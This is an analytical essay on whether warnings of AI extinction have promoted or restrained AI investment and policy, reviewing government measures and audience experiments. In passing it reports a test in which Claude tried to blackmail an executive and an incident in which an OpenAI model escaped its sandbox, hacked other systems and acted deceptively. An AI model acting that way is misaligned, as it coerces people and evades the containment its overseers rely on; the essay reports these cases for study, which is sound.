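Governments usually have to explain why they want a programme or a law, while investors rarely publish their reasons for buying a share. If warnings of extinction bring state support for AI, some officials who asked for money to build it should have mentioned the danger. Most people who give the warnings want restraint, so this section also examines whether governments have imposed any.

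### The letter to Roosevelt

At least once, scientists who warned a government about a weapon helped to start a programme to build it. On 2 August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter about uranium to President Franklin Roosevelt, which he had written with the physicist Leó Szilárd. According to the text in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Albert Einstein, Leó Szilárd and the letter that led to Manhattan Project*, Einstein thought it almost certain that physicists could soon set off a nuclear chain reaction. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, one of which might destroy a whole port if carried there by boat.

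Einstein suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep government departments informed, secure a supply of uranium ore and find money for experiments that had outgrown university budgets. The Library of Congress (2020) calls the request for money rather indirect. Einstein wrote that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovakian mines it had taken over, and that researchers at a Berlin institute were repeating some of the American work, but he neither claimed that Germany was building a bomb nor asked the United States to build one.

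The letter reached Roosevelt in October. Roosevelt (1939) replied in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* that he had found the information so important that he had convened a board, with representatives of the Army and Navy, to investigate. This is unusually strong evidence that a warning led a government to act, because the head of the government gave the warning as his reason.

Even so, Einstein's letter led to less than people often suppose. The board's first grant was about $6,000. The full bomb programme began more than two years later, after Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor and British scientists had concluded that an aircraft could carry such a bomb, which Einstein had doubted. The United States might well have built the bomb without the letter, perhaps somewhat later.

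Einstein's letter is also an imperfect precedent for the AI warnings of 2023. It was private, and in it he described the loss of a port rather than of humanity, named a rival and proposed a course of action. The one-sentence extinction statement was public, with no mention of a rival and no request for a programme. The letter looks much more like Sam Altman's 2015 email to Elon Musk, in which Altman named Google as the rival and proposed a project. Einstein's later remark about Germany's failure to build a bomb suggests that the rival mattered most to him too.

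### An essay that asked the state to race

Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", the 2024 essay that gave his investment fund its name, is the closest modern counterpart to Einstein's letter. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States has to win.

Most of the chapter is about military power. Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. He also thinks China could catch up by stealing American algorithms and building power stations faster than the United States.

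Aschenbrenner treats the danger of losing control of AI as a further reason to hurry. He expects that developers may need to pause for perhaps six months, when AI is improving fastest, to make sure they can trust it. A country could do that and stay ahead if its lead were two years, but not if it were two months. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks any government that believed in superintelligence enough to fear it would also believe it had to get it first.

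At least one influential author has used the risk of catastrophe to argue for a national effort to build AI. But his argument doesn't depend on that risk, since he thinks the military advantage is reason enough. If he had left China out of the argument, the danger alone would have been a reason to go slowly.

Aschenbrenner presented a government project partly as a forecast. He expected the United States to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to the chapter summaries in Bmann Consulting's *Situational Awareness*. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that such forecasts help bring about the race they describe. It draws on Nathan Sears, who studied why governments failed to remove threats to humanity during the twentieth century and found that appeals to protect humanity tended to lose out to appeals to protect the nation through force and deterrence. This may explain how a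 warning about everyone's survival could become an argument for one country's weapons. Showing that this happened here would require finding an official who read the essay and acted on it.

The essay reached people close to power. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended it online in September 2024. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a paper on how the United States might run such a project, has footnotes linking to her post and to the essay. But the paper also dwells on worries about a rival, specifically Chinese spying and sabotage through parts made abroad. The footnotes are good evidence that advocates of a state project had read Aschenbrenner, but it is hard to infer from them what persuaded those advocates.

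### The commission's Manhattan Project

The same footnotes link to the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report's first recommendation, published in November 2024, was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies the highest priority rating. All 12 members voted for the report.

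The commissioners gave China, military power and economic gain as their reasons. They wrote that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favour and benefit economically far into the century. The recommendation itself contains no warning of extinction or loss of control, and no measure to prevent either.

Axios (2025) later asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the programme to his colleagues, about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way", but that he would rather the American government had this capability than the Chinese government. Ryan Calo had predicted this kind of response in Undark in 2023, writing that policymakers who heard that AI posed an existential risk might decide they had better not let China get there first.

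Kuiken's answer fits the critics' theory, but the reporter had brought up the danger, and Kuiken treated it as an objection to his plan. He argued for the plan by saying that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States should expect China to surprise it.

The commission had little evidence even for the rivalry. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), an article in the Obsolete newsletter, points out that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The article compares this with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians claimed that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. Intelligence later showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental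 missiles and the Americans had dozens, but by then the false claim had helped justify a large military build-up.

A reader named Seth replied that the article relied too heavily on China's official 2017 plan, which is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now. But he also thought that China was probably still deciding whether to race, and that American hostility could lead it to do so. If he is right, a commission that exaggerated China's rivalry might help to cause it. Talk about China would then promote AI development even if no one had mentioned extinction.

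### What two presidents ordered

The commission could only advise, but Presidents Biden and Trump each issued orders. Biden's are especially useful here because he addressed both building AI and its dangers in the same document.

In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden justified building AI by pointing to competitors who were "working hard to catch up". He told agencies to attract foreign AI experts, speed up permits for AI infrastructure and plan for large-scale AI when building computing facilities. He set aside no new money for this and told agencies to make public investments under their existing powers.

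In a separate part of the memorandum, Biden told the government's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. The tests were meant to show, among other things, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, behave maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things. The fear of AI acting on its own therefore appears in the orders to test AI, while the orders to build it are tied to fear of competitors. Critics who think warnings promote AI would have expected the fear of AI acting on its own to be among the reasons to build it too.

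A year later, Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), begins with "a race for global technology dominance" and calls for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project. It directed the Department of Energy to combine government supercomputers and scientific data into a platform where AI agents could test hypotheses. Trump promised faster discoveries, stronger national security, more energy and more productive workers. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, and the order's safeguards mostly concern cybersecurity, intellectual property and who may use the platform.

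The comparison of Genesis with the Manhattan Project is probably weak evidence of concern about danger. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, also mentioned the Apollo programme in the Department of Energy's launch statement, and his department grew out of the Manhattan Project. Its stated aim for Genesis was to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

The language has since become grander. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) listed new grants for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which brought the first year's total to 297 projects. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book had made "superintelligence" widely known as the name of a danger. The department may have taken the word from people who warned about AI, but it adopted none of their alarm.

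The funding figures are harder to interpret than the reasons for the funding. In July, Washenko (2026) reported in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* that several agencies were contributing to a $5 billion effort. FedScoop described $320 million in investment that the Department of Energy announced in December 2025 and a later call for proposals worth $293 million.

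Some of the money for AI would have come out of other science. For fiscal 2027, Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the department moved that sum from its Office of Science. The total request for its science offices rose by only $116 million, and biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its budget. The House's spending bill gave the new office nothing. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Darío Gil, who runs the Genesis Mission, has denied that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

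Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies also offered the programme $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Anthropic's share sale in November raised almost nineteen times the $5 billion that Washenko reported for the whole mission. Even if warnings had led to all of the Genesis funding, they would have added little to what private investors were already spending.

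### What the warnings did for restraint

In April 2023, amid warnings about existential risk from AI, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models. In June it put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had recently published an essay urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". Under him, the taskforce turned to testing frontier models for dangerous abilities, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

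Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted the one-sentence extinction statement in a speech that October. A few days later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The warnings seem to have led Britain to spend money it had meant for building AI on checking whether AI was safe. They did not lead to a law. Sunak said he would not rush to regulate, and companies gave the institute access to their models voluntarily.

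The Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement, helped to draft California's SB 1047 (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them, to be able to shut them down, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. Legislators passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 (Bareis and colleagues wrongly date the veto to August). Newsom objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

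Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, exactly a year later. Since January 2026, large developers in California have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Legislators defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Their list of causes includes a model that escapes its developer's control, which is the central fear behind the warnings, though the law's threshold for harm is far below extinction.

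New York and Illinois have gone somewhat further. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 report in the trade publication The Paypers. A first violation can cost them up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028.

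In the latest proposal, on 30 November 2026, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter reported in December that he had indicated these principles should come before a British AI law. So far the proposal is mostly another warning, though it comes from an unusually powerful person.

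| Measure | Main stated reason | Money | Binding duties on AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national security memorandum (2024) | Competitors catching up | No new sum | None in the testing of models, which is voluntary |
| Call for a US AGI programme (2024) | China, military and economic advantage | None, since the commission only advises | None |
| Genesis Mission (2025) | A technology race and faster science | $5 billion across several agencies | None on how they develop AI |
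| UK taskforce and Safety Institute (2023) | Catastrophic harm | £100 million at first | None |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic harm from future models | None | None, because of the veto |
| California's SB 53 (in force 2026) | Catastrophic risk, including loss of control | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| New York's RAISE Act (in force 2027) | Serious harm from frontier models | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours |
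| Illinois's SB 315 (in force 2027) | Serious harm from frontier models | Cost of audits falls on developers | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| Burnham's proposed compact (2026) | AI improving itself beyond human control | None yet | None yet |

Most of the money in the table is for building AI, and officials justified it without mentioning extinction. All the binding duties are in laws about serious harm, and SB 1047 and its successor are clearly linked to people who gave the warnings. Judging only by the stated reasons, the warnings did more to restrain AI than to promote it.

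But they haven't restrained it much. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect it. The pause letter of 2023 asked companies to stop training more powerful models for a time, and none of the duties in the table requires that. The laws may not even deter investors. Shen's study of newspaper coverage suggested that investors care how clear AI policy is, and a company that knows what it must publish may look like a safer investment than one waiting to find out.

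### Whether the rules help the largest companies

Some critics think the laws themselves could be a form of promotion. They make the regulatory-capture argument that large companies welcome rules they can afford and their smaller competitors cannot, so a frightened legislature might protect the companies it meant to control.

Suppose that complying with one of these laws costs $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but roughly 0.015% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would be exempt from the main duties, because legislators set the threshold at $500 million. The burden relative to revenue would therefore be greatest for a company that has just grown large enough for the law to apply.

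A licence would protect established companies better, because newcomers would need permission to compete. Altman suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, but California, New York and Illinois did not create one. The capture argument therefore fits Altman's proposal better than the laws that legislators passed. It also does not easily explain why several large companies lobbied against SB 1047.

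In Undark, Calo made the more modest prediction that efforts to reduce extinction risk would consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science labs, all of which would cost companies far less than fixing the harms AI already causes. The safety plans that developers must publish resemble his white papers, because each company writes its own. Incident reports and independent audits are more demanding than he expected, but he was right that such measures cost little compared with, for example, compensating workers whom AI displaces.

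Critics have also accused people who warn about AI of capturing governments. *Views on AI aren't binary* records their complaint that people worried about extinction were better at getting sympathetic colleagues into influential positions. Hogarth's appointment fits this complaint. So does the European Commission's choice in 2024 of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who warns of extinction, to chair a working group on rules for general-purpose AI. But both men favoured more caution, so any capture probably added to the deterrent effect.

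Bareis and colleagues argue that concern about extinction reached the centre of American policymaking through Musk's alliance with Trump and Vice President JD Vance's ties to Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. This is hard to believe, since Thiel and Andreessen have both attacked the people who warn about AI. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Bareis and colleagues carefully reviewed the assumptions in 81 academic papers about existential risk, but their remarks on American politics appear in the introduction and are not based on that review.

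### Governments had older reasons

Governments wanted AI well before the warnings of 2023. China's State Council announced a plan in July 2017 for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* interprets this as an ordinary industrial target and notes that the same plan called for laws and ethical standards. In the United States, a national security commission on AI urged Congress in 2021 to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, largely because of China. That is more than six times the figure for Genesis, and the commission asked for it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

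This is a good reply to the claim that the open letters of 2023 made governments want AI, but a weaker one to claims about earlier warnings. Chinese officials reportedly took AI much more seriously after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. A critic could therefore argue that Musk's fear of AI led him to invest in DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, which in turn led to China's plan. Each step is plausible, but the argument needs all of them to hold, and Musk's money may not have made the difference, since Google bought DeepMind two years before the match.

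### A warning or a claim about capability

It is hard to tell from the government record whether officials were responding to a warning about AI or to a claim about what it can do. The commissioners who wanted an AGI programme described AGI as a system that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". People who warn of extinction usually start from the same description, and so do executives who want to sell AGI. Kuiken's remark that everyone was heading towards AGI suggests that he had been watching the companies, but he could also have picked up the idea from someone who feared AGI, and no published document would show which.

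The reasons officials give also depend on the kind of document they are writing. A president asking for money has to promise a benefit or point to a rival, while a legislator proposing a restriction has to describe a harm. An official who privately wanted to build AI because it frightened him might still write about jobs and China. The Genesis order's omission of extinction is therefore weaker evidence against the critics than it first appears.

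The 2023 extinction statement warned of a danger without describing what AI could do or who else might build it. Sunak and Ursula von der Leyen both repeated it, and Sunak set up an institute to test models. Aschenbrenner's essay, by contrast, combined the danger with a detailed forecast of AI's abilities and a hostile rival, and people planning a national superintelligence project cited it. Two texts are far too few to settle the matter, but they suggest that governments respond cautiously to a warning about danger alone and want to build AI when the warning also describes a rival.

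Researchers could test this further by checking the commission's hearing transcripts to see whether any witness described losing control of AI before the commissioners decided to recommend a race. The commission held six public hearings in 2024, including one on emerging technologies, heard from 59 witnesses and put the transcripts on its website. Historians will probably have to wait a long time to read the classified annex to Biden's memorandum, which covers national security, including adversaries' use of AI.

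## Experiments on how audiences react to warnings

Officials and investors may give whatever reasons suit their listeners. An experimenter can avoid relying on those reasons by randomly choosing who reads a warning and comparing their answers with those of people who did not. If the groups are large, they should differ in little except the warning, so the second group's answers show roughly how the first would have answered without it, and the difference between them shows the warning's effect.

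A warning can promote AI by making it look powerful only if readers come to think AI is more capable and this makes them more eager to use it, fund it or see it built. Researchers have tested something close to each effect, but apparently never both on the same people.

### Whether extinction headlines distract people

The largest experiments tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for three online experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

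Each participant in the main groups read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as an existential risk, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in tone. They also registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

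Extinction headlines did not clearly distract people from AI's present harms. In February, people who read these headlines rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms on a five-point scale. In June the increase was 0.12 points, which was no longer significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses. The best evidence for distraction came in May, when readers of extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and in June the difference was small and in the opposite direction. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause present harms than an existential catastrophe.

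This is good evidence against the idea that each reader has a fixed amount of worry. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited. A committee that spends a week on extinction can't use the same week for a hearing on biased hiring software, and Nicolas Kayser-Bril has made this kind of complaint about the European Commission. The control group also read nothing about AI, so even an extinction headline may have reminded people of other things they disliked about AI.

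### Whether people take danger for power

Hoes and Gilardi also came close to testing the first step of the promotion claim. On a five-point scale, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 points in June. On a ten-point scale in June, the increase was 0.31 points and was not statistically significant after correction.

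This does not prove that warnings make AI look more capable, because the question asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Someone who came to see AI as more dangerous, but no cleverer, could give a higher answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question combined different things, and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Being able to cause a disaster is also different from being able to do useful work. A leaky reactor, for example, is more capable of causing a catastrophe than a sound one, but it is no more valuable.

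In the May experiment, the researchers asked people how powerful they thought AI was, how they felt about it, and whether they supported policies to govern it. The main text of their article gives none of those results. Their data is in a public archive, so another researcher could probably check fairly quickly whether extinction headlines made AI look powerful.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans with no background in computer science before and after they read a packet of alarming texts. The packet contained parts of an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news story about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google and warning of danger, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

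Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They found strong evidence that people came to think worse of AI's effect on society (about 147,000 to 1) and lost confidence in safety testing (37 to 1). But the data favoured no change, by 7 to 1, on a combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, which included whether it would be at least as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years. The readers therefore don't seem to have become more impressed by AI.

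The combined measure is not ideal here because it also included whether people would prefer an AI as their doctor or teacher. The results for the separate questions about ability were inconclusive. The comparison also had only 97 people and no control group. It is still the most direct evidence on the first step, and it is weak evidence against the critics' view.

The main part of the same study tested another theory of hype. Critics such as Emily Bender object to describing AI as if it were a person, for example by calling its errors "hallucinations". Hou and colleagues gave another 718 people neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems, worded in either human or mechanical terms. The wording made little or no difference to what people thought. People who read the alarming packet did use more human terms when they later described a conversation with a chatbot. Hou and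 colleagues call this evidence strong, but their Bayes factor of 2.7 would usually count as weak.

### What frightened readers want done

Readers may want governments to restrain AI, whatever they conclude about its power. Johanna, who posted the results of an Oxford master's dissertation to the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read an article. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and might become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. One focused on the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

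All three articles made people more likely than the control group to want a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. If the critics are right, the articles should have promoted AI instead, because they describe rapid progress and great power along with the danger. The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. It also raised the share of people who called the existential risk extremely high from 2% to 9%.

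Factors other than fear also mattered. Readers of the hopeful article supported regulation most, though the difference from the other two articles could be due to chance. They found it more credible than the frightening one and were more inclined to think that regulation would work. Johanna advises caution about all these results because the study, a first of its kind, tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

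These results suggest that warnings turn public opinion against AI, but they don't rule out that warnings also promote investment. Johanna asked about a pause but not about buying shares, and a person can want the government to pause AI and still buy shares in it in case the pause never comes.

Opinions also don't deter anyone until people act on them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tried to find out which messages about AI would move Americans to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025 they showed each of 1,063 people 15 sets of four messages and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set.

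Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and ranked last or second to last in most groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This fits the suspicion that much of the public half-believes the warnings and does little about them.

The method can only rank messages against each other, so a message could come last and still affect people. The results also depend on which messages are tested. For example, a single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health. Two of the paper's four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI safety, and the results follow a long argument that people avoid thinking about death.

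A low score for extinction suggests that the warnings do little to deter ordinary voters. If so, even a modest promotional effect among a few investors could outweigh the deterrent effect on the public. The score does not show that the warnings promote AI, because nobody in the test had a chance to support it.

Who gives the warning may also matter. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

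Before the second round in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious used this story in place of the executives and found it had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Warnings that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible, and conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation.

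Engagious does not give the number of participants or their scores, and it changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as by openly comparing AI risk to science fiction. The incident therefore may not explain all of the difference between rounds. Still, the contrast counts against the critics' view that executives' warnings are good advertising, since half the audience did not find the warnings convincing. The incident was a much better demonstration of AI's power, because it showed that a model could break out and hack other systems, but people who heard about it wanted more control over AI.

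The groups were not eager for powerful AI in general. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, and participants did not believe many of its promises about health, food and economic growth. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, the same worry that led a congressional commission to recommend a race for AGI, but most of them favoured a binding international agreement instead.

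### Whether fear sells AI to customers

The people who decide whether a company uses AI are a more important audience for the AI industry than focus groups. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on 1,995 managers, about half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 they randomly assigned each manager to watch one of three videos, each about two minutes long. One summarised evidence that AI displaces workers, another that it makes them more productive, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies.

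Managers who saw the video about displaced workers were less willing to adopt AI or recommend it to others than managers who saw a neutral video. Their scores were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations lower on average. If the answers follow a bell curve, 66% to 69% of them scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the 50% expected if the video had no effect.

That is a large effect for a two-minute video, especially since more than 70% of these managers had felt positive about AI beforehand and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly.

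The result is evidence against the idea that frightening people sells AI to businesses. The managers became less convinced of AI's benefits, even though a video about displaced workers implies that AI can do those workers' jobs, which could appeal to employers. They also became more worried about AI's risks, and Merritt and colleagues estimate that the two changes contributed about equally to the drop. The managers also planned to employ fewer people, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they were not keeping staff in place of AI and seem to have become more cautious about both.

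The video about productivity had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already believed its message. Merritt and colleagues could rule out an average effect larger than 0.2 standard deviations. The video did make managers whose teams rarely used AI more likely to recommend it. This fits the prediction that people who know least about a technology learn most from hearing that it is powerful, although these managers heard it from an encouraging video rather than an alarming one.

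A warning of extinction might put managers off less than a warning of job loss, because a manager who adopts AI may have to dismiss people they know, whereas no manager's purchase will noticeably change the chance that humanity dies out. The experiment also did not test whether companies buy AI to defend themselves against AI, as an analyst told Axios they would have to. Testing this would require a video about criminals who use AI, followed by a question about the security budget.

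In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied how bad news affects public demand for AI. They gave 2,142 Americans either no text or a short text about AI's effect on the environment. People who read that AI consumes enormous amounts of electricity said they would use it less, by about 9 points on the survey's scale. They were also less supportive of government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI, by about 6 points, though this difference was statistically significant only after adjustment for people's backgrounds and habits.

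The bad news had no detectable effect on whether people would pay for a premium chatbot subscription or choose an AI-controlled thermostat. Good news about the environment raised interest in both and increased support for the subsidies by about 15 points. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". The comparison isn't quite fair, because the good news was about energy use in buildings, which the thermostats and subsidies were meant to address, while the bad news was about AI in general.

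Of the questions in these studies, the one about subscriptions came closest to testing whether people would spend money on AI after hearing something bad about it. The results show no sign that they would. But high electricity consumption does not make AI sound clever, so a critic could reasonably object that it was the wrong kind of bad news to test.

Experiments in China better separate a claim about AI's power from the fear it causes. In *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of presenting the same forecast. In one example, the first version was that AI will replace 77% of human jobs, including jobs in services, manufacturing and agriculture. The second version only added a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%). In all seven experiments, people who saw this kind of breakdown felt less threatened. Wu and colleagues think this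 is because people average the smaller numbers instead of adding them, and so judge the whole forecast less likely to come true.

In the sixth experiment, people who saw the breakdown also showed more support for policies to promote AI research, and their lower sense of threat statistically accounted for the difference. In the seventh, they were more willing to recommend jobs that involve working with AI. If fear attracted money and talent, both results should have gone the other way. The breakdown made mass unemployment seem less likely as well as less frightening, so we cannot conclude that fear alone made the difference. But either explanation is hard to reconcile with the critics' theory, because support was higher among people who found AI less formidable.

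### Ordinary readers and people with money

Most of this evidence goes against a promotion effect among the public and managers. The people who founded and funded the frontier companies are a much smaller group and may react differently. Most participants came from online panels such as Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A typical experiment also counts every participant equally, while investment depends on how much money each person has.

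Suppose 1,000 people read a warning. It frightens 999 of them, who each own $100 in AI shares and sell a tenth of their holding, for a total of $9,990. The remaining reader owns $10 million in AI shares and buys 1% more, adding $100,000. An experimenter who counted people would report that the warning deterred 99.9% of them, although it raised investment by about $90,000. Musk's support for OpenAI is a real case in which one frightened person mattered more than a very large number of survey participants.

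For most of the past decade, the people who gave the warnings mostly aimed them at this smaller group, which the larger experiments did not sample. Campaigns to reach the general public through social media creators are a recent change of strategy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the previous decade on non-profits and grants that urged elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This created a "pipeline of talent" into universities, think tanks, government and the AI companies themselves. This is some evidence that warnings bring staff to AI companies, though some of those people might have worked there anyway.

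*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports an experiment on specialists. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. Each was randomly assigned one of four readings. Three were warnings, including part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

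The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. One statement, about capability, was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. The experts became slightly more concerned about risk, but none of the changes was statistically significant. Even Aschenbrenner's vivid forecast had much the same effect as the magazine article.

This might mean people who already know a lot about AI learn little from a warning, as assumed in the worked example of the investor. The study might also have been too small. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so Field could easily have missed anything but a large change.

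In written comments, one expert complained that the reading extrapolated from past growth in the way Ray Kurzweil does. Although the survey was about AI safety, another expert objected that the United States was restricting AI while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. This is only one comment, but it resembles the reasoning of officials who have called for an AI race.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found a similar difference between newcomers and experts. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, where Soares argued that superhuman AI would threaten humanity with extinction and Kestin raised objections. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose from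 around 50% to around 70%. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among the ten who called themselves experts, nobody raised it and two lowered it.

The participants had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares didn't ask what they would do with their money. But if newcomers generally react most, a new warning should have little effect on today's AI investors in either direction. It is too late to run an experiment on people who were newcomers when DeepMind was looking for its first investors.

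| Study | Who took part | Subject of the warning | Belief in AI's power | Support or demand for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | US and UK public | Existential risk | Measured, but not reported in the main text | Feelings and policy views, also not reported there |
| Hou and colleagues | US public | Catastrophe | Partly, through views on replacing workers | Only preference for AI doctors and teachers |
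| Johanna | US public | Catastrophe | Not reported | Support for regulation and a pause |
| Field | AI experts | Catastrophe | Whether current methods can produce AGI | Not measured after the reading |
| Merritt and colleagues | US and UK managers | Job loss | Perceived benefits | Intent to adopt or recommend AI |
| Brodeur and colleagues | US public | Environment | Not reported | Intended use, subscriptions and subsidies |
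| Wu and colleagues | People in China | Job loss | Likelihood of job loss | Support for AI research |

None of these researchers measured willingness to invest in AI after a warning of extinction. They mostly followed extinction warnings with questions about risk and regulation, and asked about demand only after other kinds of warnings.

### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would need participants who control money or budgets, such as venture capitalists, pension fund managers and officials, alongside members of the public. Specialists can be recruited for such research. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both AI researchers and the public how far they would support an AI project at a technology company if they believed its model had subjective experience. The two groups' average support differed significantly, which is a good reason not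 to assume that investors think like the public.

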